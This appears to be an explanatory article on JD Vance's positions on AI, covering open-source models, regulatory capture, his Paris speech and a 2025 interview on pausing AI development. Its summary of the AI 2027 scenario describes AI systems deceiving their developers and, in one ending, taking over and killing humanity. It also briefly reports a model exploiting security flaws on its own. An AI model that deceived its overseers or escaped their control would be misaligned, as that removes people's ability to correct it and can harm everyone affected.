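# JD Vance on AI: open-source models, regulatory capture and the question of a pause

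## Who Vance is and what shaped his view of AI companies

JD Vance has been vice president of the United States since January 2025. A Republican, he represented Ohio in the Senate for the two years before that, and he was previously a venture capitalist. His position on artificial intelligence fits neither party's usual line. He distrusts the large technology companies, and he also distrusts most proposals to regulate AI, largely because he suspects those companies would benefit from them. He made that argument as a senator in 2024, repeated it to foreign governments in Paris in February 2025 and returned to it in September 2026, when leaders of AI companies were themselves asking for limits. In a May 2025 interview, he also discussed whether the United States could pause AI development.

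### From venture capital to the Senate

Vance came to technology as an investor, after serving in the Marines and attending Yale Law School (McKenna, 2024, *Venture capitalists get one of their own with Trump’s VP pick*). At Yale in 2011 he heard a talk by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and an early investor in Facebook. According to *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, Thiel spoke about stagnation, arguing that technology firms were putting their talent into social media and other things people already wanted while neglecting harder problems. Vance later credited Thiel with turning him away from a career in corporate law (Webster, 2024, *Peter Thiel gave J.D. Vance his start in venture capital*).

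In 2016 Vance joined Mithril, a firm Thiel had founded, and published *Hillbilly Elegy*, the memoir that made him famous. Accounts differ on how much investing he did at Mithril. One former colleague told the Wall Street Journal that he never saw Vance in the office, while another, Crystal McKellar, called him "a great VC". His work at his next firm, Revolution, run by AOL co-founder Steve Case, is better documented. He led or co-led 14 deals there, by one source's count, including some in defence and AI start-ups. He also ran a $150 million fund for very young companies outside the usual technology centres. In January 2020 he launched his own firm, Narya, in Ohio. Axios' *J.D. Vance launches VC fund for startups beyond Silicon Valley* (2020) reported that he hoped to fill a gap left by venture investors, who concentrate their money in California, New York and Massachusetts and seldom look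 elsewhere.

Narya's backers included industry insiders such as Thiel, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to Axios' *J.D. Vance's short career in venture capital* (2024). The article judged Vance's career, six years at three firms, too short to count as either a success or a failure. That career is also thin evidence of technical knowledge, but it helps explain how he thinks, since a venture investor makes money when a newcomer takes customers from an established company. Vance and Thiel, for example, backed Rumble, a video site that presents itself as a competitor to Google's YouTube, according to Roll Call's *Once a tech investor, Vance is now Big Tech critic*.

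Thiel also helped Vance in politics. In 2021 he arranged the meeting with Donald Trump that eventually led to Trump's endorsement, and he gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, at the time the largest sum anyone had given for a single Senate race. He introduced Vance to David Sacks, another PayPal veteran, who raised money for the campaign and later advised Trump on AI.

From January 2023, Vance sat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's work on communications, consumer protection and technology. He favored government intervention in several of these areas. He co-sponsored a bill that would require companies that make apps for young children to design them to prevent harms such as bullying and sexual exploitation. He wanted to narrow Section 230, the law that shields online companies from lawsuits over what their users post. He backed another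 $7 billion in internet subsidies for poor households, against the wishes of senior Republicans. In May 2023 he wrote to two Biden officials to oppose trade-treaty clauses on the free flow of data, which critics thought would let technology firms escape future American rules. A general dislike of regulation therefore cannot explain his later objections to AI safety rules.

### Google and Lina Khan

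Vance's quarrel with Google predates the AI boom. Roll Call reports that in 2021 he filed a brief in a lawsuit in which Ohio's attorney general asked a court to declare Google a public utility, which would give it duties like those of a telephone company. He went further on 23 February 2024, during a dispute over historical images from Google's Gemini model. In a post on X quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Vance says FTC’s Lina Khan doing ‘pretty good job’*, he wrote that it was "time to break Google up" and complained of "monopolistic control of information".

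Four days later he spoke at RemedyFest, an antitrust conference organised by Bloomberg and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Republicans often attacked Lina Khan, whom President Biden had put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. But Vance told the audience that she was "doing a pretty good job", and The Hill's *Vance* gives his reasons. For decades American enforcers had judged mergers and dominant firms by the consumer welfare standard, which in practice meant looking mainly at whether customers would pay more. A free search engine passes that test easily. Khan also looked at other things, such as how concentrated an industry was. Vance liked this "broader understanding" of competition and wanted a "pro-innovation, pro-competition" market under a policy less "obsessed on pricing power".

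His party was unconvinced. Giovanetti (2024), in *Is Lina Khan REALLY Doing a Good Job at the FTC?*, asked whether Vance was an example of populist and progressive extremes meeting. Khan's record in court gave critics a stronger argument, since judges had refused to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard and Meta's purchase of the fitness-app developer Within. Vance kept his view during the 2024 presidential campaign but expressed it with more reserve. In the Washington Examiner's *Vance praises Biden-appointed FTC Chairwoman Khan for avoiding ‘ridiculous woke stuff’*, he commends her for going after large technology companies and keeping the agency out of cultural politics.

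Vance combines two complaints about Google, that it is so large that rivals cannot get started and that it is a threat to free speech. When he called it "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" on Fox News in March 2024, he was referring to left-wing bias. At RemedyFest he said he worried that some of his allies on competition were "a little too pro-censorship". Either problem can exist without the other, since ten small search engines might all share a political slant and a single dominant one might be neutral. Vance tends to treat more competition as the cure for both, which is plausible only if the newcomers differ in outlook from the firms they displace.

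### Why the same suspicion favours less AI regulation

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, as Google is in web search. In AI, the incumbents are the large technology companies and the leading AI laboratories. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation ends up serving the firms it should restrain, often at the expense of new competitors. The U.S. Civil Aeronautics Board is a textbook example. From 1938 to 1978 it decided which airlines could fly which routes between states, and it never admitted a new airline to the group of major carriers.

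A rule can also favour incumbents without anyone having captured the regulator. Suppose an AI law required tests and legal work costing $2 million a year. Google could easily pay that, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank might close. Vance's example is the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which he says leaves small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of enormous fines. Evidence that a rule burdens small firms more does not show that large firms wrote it or wanted it for that reason.

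Open-source AI lets small firms build products without relying on the incumbents' services. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-source model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is an example. Specialists often prefer the term "open-weight model", because the developer may publish the parameters, or weights, but keep the training data private. Politicians usually say "open source" whether or not the data is public. People can use a closed model only through its developer's own service. With OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, customers sent their questions to the company's servers and never held the model itself. A start-up that builds on a closed model therefore depends on the developer's prices and permission, which it can avoid by building on downloaded weights.

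Vance wants government to act against Google but avoid heavy AI regulation, and both positions follow from the same reasoning. He sees concentrated private power as a danger in itself and looks to new competitors to check it. In his view, Google's dominance blocks those competitors, and heavy AI rules would also block them by raising the cost of entry. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* quotes the political analyst Jon Lieber, who first described Vance as a cross between "a tech bro" and "a luddite" but then interpreted him in a similar way, as an opponent of centralised power.

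Vance's reasoning depends on assumptions that he has not always spelled out. One is that AI rules would fall on small developers, yet a legislature can exempt them, for instance by covering only models above a certain training cost. Another is that small developers can compete in the areas that matter most. Lieber cautioned that Vance's outlook would be bad for innovation if only large incumbents can afford the energy and computing power that AI needs, which is a serious worry for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. The reasoning also puts competition above safety without comparing the two, although a dangerous model is no less dangerous when a small company makes it. GZERO Media points out that Khan herself supports AI regulation, so a person can accept the antitrust half of the argument and reject the rest.

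Like Vance, Thiel and Andreessen oppose AI rules that might entrench large firms, and Andreessen co-wrote a manifesto for "Little Tech", meaning start-ups. Because both men make their money investing in start-ups, Third Way's memo questioned whether they and Vance held this view on principle or because it was good for the two investors' portfolios. Vance's financial ties and friendships cannot settle the question. He called for Google's break-up despite Schmidt's investment in Narya, and he supported internet subsidies that had no obvious pay-off for venture investors. His backers' interests and his own convictions probably favour the same AI policies, which makes his motives hard to test. He applies a harsher standard to incumbents, treating their interest in a rule as a reason to suspect it. Others share that suspicion. When AI companies again asked for limits in December 2026, Political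 Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) questioned whether they simply wanted to block new competitors.

### What a vice president can decide

Becoming vice president gave Vance a larger audience for his views but little formal power. According to the National Constitution Center, the Constitution has the vice president preside over the Senate, vote there only to break a tie, and take over if the president dies, resigns or cannot serve. Nearly everything else depends on the president. The Justice Department's *Participation of the Vice President in the Affairs of the Executive Branch* (1961) concluded that a vice president may represent the president in negotiations abroad at the highest level and has a seat by law on the National Security Council, but cannot take over decisions that require the president's personal judgment, such as whether to sign or veto a bill. Vance therefore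 cannot impose an AI law or a pause on his own authority.

Vance can bring people together and press a case. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a conference call he held with leading technology executives in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws on its own. Others can also seek influence through his office. When the White House shelved an executive order on AI oversight that May, people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk and others had brought this about partly by appealing to Vance's staff. But the decision was Trump's, and he signed a milder order in June. It applied only to advanced models and made testing before release voluntary, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

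A vice president's speeches also carry weight because listeners take them as what the president would say if he were there, as Mannes observes in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?* about Vance's first trip abroad. That makes the Paris speech a statement of administration policy, unlike Vance's remarks as a senator.

### The Paris speech

Vance opened his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He later said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, stay free of ideological bias and benefit workers, and he warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". He said those demanding the most aggressive rules were "very often the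 people who already have an incumbent advantage", and he urged governments to ask, whenever a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. He said American law would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field".

Vance's wording is more careful than its reputation suggests, because "very often" leaves room for exceptions. It is reasonable to ask any lobbyist who benefits from a rule, but asking doesn't show that a particular rule is bad, and Vance named no company or rule in that passage. One prominent incumbent at the summit was not asking for more regulation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Sky News that Europe did not have to regulate more, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) report in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the…’*. More than 60 countries, including China,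 signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, but the United States did not.

Nineteen months later Vance was using blunter language. Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), a wire story from the Indian news agency IANS, has him likening the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. His main statements on AI and the companies behind it, in order, are these:

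| Date | Setting | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2024 | Post on X | Calls for the break-up of Google during the Gemini dispute |
| 27 February 2024 | RemedyFest conference | Praises Lina Khan's antitrust enforcement |
| July 2024 | Senate Commerce Committee hearing | Warns that AI safety rules could entrench incumbents |
| 11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Puts opportunity before safety and questions incumbents' motives |
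| May 2025 | Interview with Ross Douthat | Discusses the AI 2027 scenario and whether the US could pause |
| September 2026 | Remarks to reporters | Compares AI companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse |

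## Open-source models and the warning about incumbent firms, 2024

### The Gemini dispute

In February 2024 users of Google's Gemini model found that it drew black Vikings, a female pope and a racially mixed group of American founding fathers. Google suspended the image feature, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the output was "completely unacceptable". On X, Vance called for Google to be broken up, and in early March he explained why to the television host Maria Bartiromo. In Fox Business' *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini debacle*, he imagined undecided voters looking up Donald Trump and Joe Biden just before voting. He said the country could not let a company with Google's politics "control the flow of information".

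Vance worried more about search than about pictures. Users quickly caught obvious mistakes like a black Viking, but a slight bias in the order of search results would be much harder to notice. Gemini's pictures are only indirect evidence that such a bias exists. Google said it had tuned the image tool to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. This explanation supports part of Vance's complaint, since it means the company's choices shaped what users saw.

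On 3 June Vance joined two other Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis and Mike Lee, in a letter to Pichai (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). The letter also covered Gemini's text responses, including its refusal to answer whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler's atrocities did more harm and its refusal to confirm that Hamas was a designated terrorist group. The senators asked whether Google knew of the problems before release, how it would change its training, and whether it would commit to putting factual accuracy ahead of ideology. They also asked what a simple public disclosure of a model's abilities and limits would look like. They acknowledged that it is hard to build a system that always gets the facts right. They did not call for breaking up Google, propose a law or mention open source.

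The accompanying press release, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), was harsher than the letter. It accused Gemini of producing outputs that "intentionally disregard" historical facts, whereas the letter said only that the model "may be misrepresenting reality". The release quotes Lummis and Lee but not Vance, so the letter, which he signed, is the better guide to his position.

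### "The solution is open source"

Besides breaking up Google, Vance favored open models as a remedy for bias. People who use a closed model have to accept whatever slant its developer gave it. If they can download a model's weights, they can train it further on their own examples, which costs far less than building one from scratch, and share the result. The journalist Robert Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist*, reported that Vance called the spread of open models "the answer" to the political slant of large technology companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* gave a similar account and added that he dismissed the risks of such models.

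The best-known version of this view is the sentence "The solution is open source". It circulated on X in July 2024, when Trump picked Vance as his running mate, and people thought Vance had said it at a Senate hearing a few days earlier. VentureBeat could not find it in the hearing record and suggested it might be somebody's summary. It is not in the official transcript of his exchange either. It probably comes from a post Vance wrote on X in March 2024, but the post's date and exact wording are unconfirmed. If that is the origin, Vance was offering open source as a solution to political bias, and his admirers later attached the line to a separate argument about safety rules.

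The remedy can work, as it did with R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 avoided subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. A month later, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions about them. Nobody outside Google could have retrained Gemini in this way. But a retrained model helps only people who look for it, and Vance's undecided voter would still be typing questions into Google. Retraining can also add a slant as easily as remove one. Competing companies can provide alternatives without releasing their weights, too. By the senators' own account, Gemini's competitors had no trouble with the question about Hamas.

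### The bias complaint in office

Vance returned to the politics of AI developers at a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas on 28 May 2025. According to Crouse (2025), in *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist*, he attributed to other people the idea that cryptocurrency is conservative and AI is a "communist technology", though headlines presented the description of AI as his own. He called the contrast a slight "overstatement" with a "fundamental element of truth", as iTiger's *J.D. Vance calls AI a 'communist technology.'* also records. His evidence was that clever right-wing people in technology tend to go into cryptocurrency and clever left-wing people into AI. This claim concerns who builds the models and doesn't establish how the models answer. He urged his audience to get involved in AI.

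Vance was less guarded on 1 December 2026, after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections, in a speech at Samford University in Birmingham, Alabama (Zimmermann, 2026, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*). *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (webindia123, 2026) reports him saying that, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of virtually every powerful model were extremely secular and extremely progressive. He said that without "accountability to the American people" they would embed their worldview in every search and chat. His one example, reported in the same article, was a claim that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Even if that is accurate, a single incident is weak evidence about "every response to every question".

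Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, objects to the exception for Musk because he is the one developer "who's been caught doing it". In May 2025, for instance, his company's chatbot Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. If the danger is that a few owners can push their politics through a widely used model, it applies to Musk too. Vance's complaint would be stronger if he objected to that power regardless of whose politics benefit.

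### The hearing of 11 July 2024

Vance gave his best-known warning about incumbents at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that was mostly about data privacy. He was questioning witnesses as a committee member, although VentureBeat wrote that he "testified". The official transcript is the committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025).

Vance began by saying that more efficient and believable chatbots could let predators "prey on children more easily online", and that the committee should be very concerned about that. But he worried that this "legitimate concern" was being used to justify premature rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" and keep out newcomers. He had noticed that chief executives of companies with a strong position in AI very often came to Congress to describe its terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation.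 He feared that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", it would benefit those companies rather than consumers.

Press accounts made Vance's warning sound more like an accusation. Faster, Please's *Can JD Vance make MAGA more pro-progress (and Up Wing)?* quotes the New York Times as reporting that he accused the companies of predicting humanity's destruction in order to obtain rules that only the largest could meet. In the transcript, he does not mention human extinction or call the executives insincere. "Regulatory capture" fairly describes his worry, but Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, used the term. Vance said neither that nor "open source" in the exchange. 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled with Trump's Vice President Pick JD Vance* reports that supporters of fast AI development still seized on his suspicion of incumbents and his complaint about left-wing bias.

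Vance put his question to Morgan Reed, the president of ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app makers. Reed agreed, and said that any company with "significant compliance resources" will normally look for ways to be ready to comply. He then described how a small business might use AI to check three years of bookkeeping and find out whether it was buying stock at the wrong time. He thought Congress should start from real harms.

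Reed's answer gives Vance less support than it seems to. A shop that uses AI on its accounts is a customer of AI developers, and a safety rule for developers need not affect it. The example doesn't show that small firms can build models that compete with Google's, or that a rule would stop them. Reed's group is also an odd ally against incumbents, since Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple. By Vance's own test, that funding is a reason to examine the group's advice more closely.

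Vance finished by asking which states had handled data privacy well. He said that states sometimes do something smart and sometimes something "very stupid", and that the federal government can learn from both before it regulates the whole country. Reed recommended the model used by Virginia and several other states. California later provided similar experience with AI safety.

### How a safety rule could protect incumbents

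Vance gave the argument in a few sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. Leading AI companies warn of dangers and ask for regulation.
2. The resulting rules bring costs that are much the same whatever the size of the company.
3. Those costs keep small companies out of the market.
4. With fewer competitors, the large companies can charge more or improve their products more slowly, and consumers lose.

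A hypothetical example illustrates the third step. If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and a company with $10 million would spend 50%.

The result changes if the law exempts small firms. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties only on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers that train models on that scale have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. The table applies the hypothetical $5 million cost to three hypothetical companies, first without an exemption and then with one at SB 53's revenue threshold.

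| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if everyone pays | Share if firms up to $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |

The smallest company now has an advantage over the incumbents. The problem Vance warned about remains in the middle row, though only in part, because a company that has just outgrown the exemption pays about 17 times as large a share as the giant. Thresholds can also be confusing. Reed told the committee that many state privacy laws exempt small businesses but define them differently, so a firm with customers in several states has to work out where it counts as small. Still, the example shows that whether a safety rule entrenches incumbents depends on how legislators write it.

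### What the companies asked for and what they opposed

Companies did ask for regulation, as Vance said. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, and Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. Licensing is the kind of rule that ought to worry Vance most, since a newcomer cannot operate without official approval. It also fits badly with open weights, because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Altman did say he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and his proposal exempted small models.

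A year later California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It would also have made developers liable for certain catastrophes if they failed to comply. Carta's *Election preview* noted in July 2024 that no existing model crossed the threshold. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which usually speaks for start-ups. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly on the grounds that smaller models outside its scope might be just as dangerous.

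Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if large companies simply wanted safety rules to keep out competitors. A defender of Vance could answer that their opposition fits his theory, because the bill would have put the costs on large developers and spared most of their rivals. That is a reasonable answer, but it means a legislator has to read each bill to see whether it burdens incumbents or their rivals, and can't infer much from the fact that a chief executive once asked Congress for regulation.

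Open-source developers objected to SB 1047 for a more specific reason, which was that a company that released a large model could have remained responsible for some of what others did with modified copies. That might have discouraged Meta from publishing its weights, which would have hurt start-ups that built on them even though the bill did not regulate those start-ups. This seems a better argument for Vance's side than the one about compliance costs, because exempting small developers would not remove this problem.

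Amba Kak, another witness at the July hearing, shared Vance's distrust of the companies but drew the opposite conclusion. Kak was co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She was answering Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had a bill that would have the Commerce Department set minimum testing standards for the riskiest AI systems. Kak said large companies were arguing that regulators should look only at what a model produces and ignore how it was trained, a position that served "their interests alone". She said companies should not "grade their own homework" and that public bodies should choose the measures for evaluating AI.

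Kak's point shows that Vance's argument overlooks other ways companies can bend policy to their advantage, such as keeping rules weak or writing the tests themselves. Doing nothing would not prevent this. Public standards might help small developers, who could use a published test instead of designing their own. But companies can capture public bodies too. In his opening statement, Senator Ted Cruz complained of officials who come from large technology companies, write rules that favour them and hope to return. Kak's proposal would need some safeguard against this, such as limits on officials moving between the regulator and the industry.

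### China and open models

Wright argued that the open models Vance favoured were helping Chinese developers, even though Vance said light regulation would help the United States beat China. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, said that most of China's homegrown models were based on Meta's Llama. Because Meta had paid for the computing power to train Llama, Chinese companies could use fewer of the advanced chips that Washington was trying to keep from them. Vance's views on trade add to the difficulty. He wanted to block joint ventures that leave American companies' technology under Chinese control, as Welch recounts in the newsletter ChinaTalk, but publishing a model's weights gives Chinese companies the technology without a joint venture.

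The investors had argued about this that same March, as Confino (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, asked Marc Andreessen whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project". Andreessen replied that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China was probably downloading everything every night. If so, keeping models closed withholds very little from China, and Americans give up the benefits of openness for nothing. But Andreessen offered no evidence for this claim, and poor security is mainly a reason to improve security. Publishing a model also lets any Chinese company build on it openly, whereas a stolen model has to stay secret.

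A better reply today is that China no longer needs America's open models, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot competing with OpenAI and Anthropic by offering cheaper models that customers can adapt and run themselves. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world by number of parameters, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). It also led open-weight models on a performance index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

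Wright could fairly answer that Llama helped Chinese companies get this far, and nobody can say how they would have done without it. But stopping American releases today would deny them much less than it would have in 2024, and it might push more of the world's developers towards Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper open alternative. Webster points out that Chinese openness is not guaranteed, since Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a July 2026 speech but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable.

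This creates a new problem for Vance, because an American start-up that wants to avoid depending on Google or OpenAI may now find that its best option is Chinese. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is trying to supply an American alternative. It is paying $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and hiring more than 100 of its engineers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026). Open models can help small companies, but so far very large companies have often had to pay for them. Nvidia is itself an established giant, and it sells more chips when more people run models. Meta, the main American publisher of open weights in 2024, was also a giant.

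Open weights also make the danger that Vance raised at the hearing harder to control. The developer of a closed chatbot can block a user who is trying to groom children, but once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what that person does with it or switch it off. Vance has not explained how he would weigh that risk against the benefits of openness.

The Trump administration supported open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that they are valuable to start-ups, researchers and businesses that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company, and that they could become global standards. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It sought to counter political bias through procurement rather than open models, with the federal government buying large language models only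 from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Vance does not appear to have made any substantial statement on open models since taking office. In the published excerpts from his Las Vegas and Samford speeches, he complains about the politics of AI developers but no longer proposes open source as a solution.

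## The May 2025 interview: AI 2027 and whether the US could pause

Three months after the Paris speech, Vance sounded more doubtful about AI. He was in Rome to lead the American delegation at Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, and Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist and fellow convert to Catholicism, was there too, as Catholic News Agency (2025) reported. They talked at the US embassy the day after the Mass. *J.D. Vance Shares How His Catholic Faith Influences His Politics* (Foust, 2025) also gives that date. The Times released the conversation and a transcript on 21 May as an episode of Douthat's podcast, *Interesting Times*.

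Religion, deportations, the courts and tariffs took up most of the hour. The episode notes to Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* list AI near the end, between the administration's tax bill and a closing message to shocked Trump voters.

### Jobs and relationships

Vance expected AI to change jobs more than abolish them. He pointed to the cash machine, which people in the 1970s thought would put bank tellers out of work. He said there were now more tellers, doing slightly different jobs, and he hoped truck drivers would likewise end up with safer and better-paid work. But the number of American tellers has been falling for more than a decade, and a cash machine does only a few tasks, whereas an AI that could do almost any job could also do the new jobs displaced workers might move into. Vance had made a similar case before, citing John Paul II to argue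 that AI can enhance the value of labour, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV and JD Vance Open a New Chapter*. He has since told the Daily Wire that government should favour policies that strengthen workers, families and communities, according to Berkemeyer's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision In Interview With Michael Knowles*.

He was more worried about almost everything outside the economy. He told Douthat that young people were dating less, and he feared that teenagers would get used to chatbots built to please them and then find real people disappointing. By September 2026 he was describing such worries in religious terms. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes him telling the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that he sensed "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. His example was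 a burial ceremony for a retired model, and he called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic".

### The scenario Vance had read

Vance then told Douthat that AI might soon leave the world without working cybersecurity, so that nobody's bank account was safe, and that it might disrupt communications in space. He said he was worried about such things and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to the podcast itself.

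The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whose conversation the Times had published six days earlier as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). The paper was *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, which the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote in a livelier style. Vance did not name it or say whether he found it convincing. The dangers he had just listed, cyberattacks and trouble in space, were ones people could cause with AI tools, whereas *AI 2027* is mainly about AI systems that their makers can no longer control. His remark shows that he knew the argument, but it is not an endorsement.

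In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds models that are especially good at AI research and uses them to build better ones. By early 2026 its methods for training AI improve 50% faster than they would without AI help, and a year later a new model triples the pace. During 2027 the company's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task, though AI 2027 says this stretch could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

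In AI 2027, competition with China gives everyone a reason to hurry. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one national effort, and its spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. An American president considering a slowdown therefore has to account for a close rival.

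AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge in the third quarter of 2027. Kokotajlo told Douthat that by then OpenBrain has handed its research to a "corporation within a corporation" made up of AIs, and its staff find signs that these AIs are deceiving them. In the "race" ending, the company takes an easy fix and keeps going, and the AIs eventually take over and kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to make a more thorough fix, rebuilding its systems so that people can check their reasoning. Humans stay in control, although a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

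Even in the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the United States slows down for a while without China, and it protects its lead by pooling its companies' computing power. A reader looking for advice about a pause would have found an argument for having a lead large enough to leave time for safety work, which an official worried about China could easily accept. The authors said they were predicting, not recommending.

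The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates several times. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median forecasts were later, and Kokotajlo told Douthat that he was already leaning towards 2028. A later update moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads, moved the dates closer again. It forecasts when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for that moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

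The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened these forecasts slightly and judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling the speed of programmers at the leading companies. The scenario's technical forecasts have held up better than its political forecast about China, where the group saw no sign that the government had consolidated the country's AI projects. This matters for Vance's answer because the national Chinese effort is a large part of why slowing down looks so dangerous in the scenario.

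### "I don't know"

Douthat asked whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. He said he did not mean the ultimate "Skynet" scenario, a reference to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Vance replied that he didn't know, citing the arms race. He asked whether Americans would find themselves enslaved to "P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and the People's Republic of China did not.

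Vance did not explain the phrase, which could mean anything from dependence on Chinese products to military defeat. Kokotajlo had described both kinds of danger to Douthat. If one country held back its superintelligent AI for a year while the other used its own freely, he said, the second would have the best products, overwhelming drone fleets and perhaps a way to defeat the first one's nuclear weapons. But Kokotajlo was assuming that both countries already had superintelligence, while Douthat had asked Vance about an earlier moment, when AI merely seemed to be slipping out of control. A few months' delay at that stage would harm the United States much less, especially if it was ahead.

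After discussing China, Vance said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the full range of changes that AI would bring, but that the Church was. He hoped that Pope Leo would take on that role. In May 2026 the Pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI and human dignity. Vance told NBC News that he had seen only summaries and portions of it, but that they sounded "very profound", according to Zeale's *Vance calls Pope Leo's new encyclical very profound*. NBC News also quoted him as saying that if "we make it through this successfully", much of the credit would belong to the moral leadership of the Pope and the Church.

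This praise commits Vance to little. In the Rome interview he also said that taking direct orders from the Vatican on policy would violate the Constitution, and that he weighs the Church's teaching when he makes his own practical judgments. The Pope might persuade people that a pause is right, but he can't find out whether a Chinese laboratory has stopped work, the problem Vance had raised.

### Pausing and racing

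A simple table from game theory makes Vance's worry precise. In it, each country either pauses or races. Each cell gives the American score and then the Chinese one. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by pausing together.

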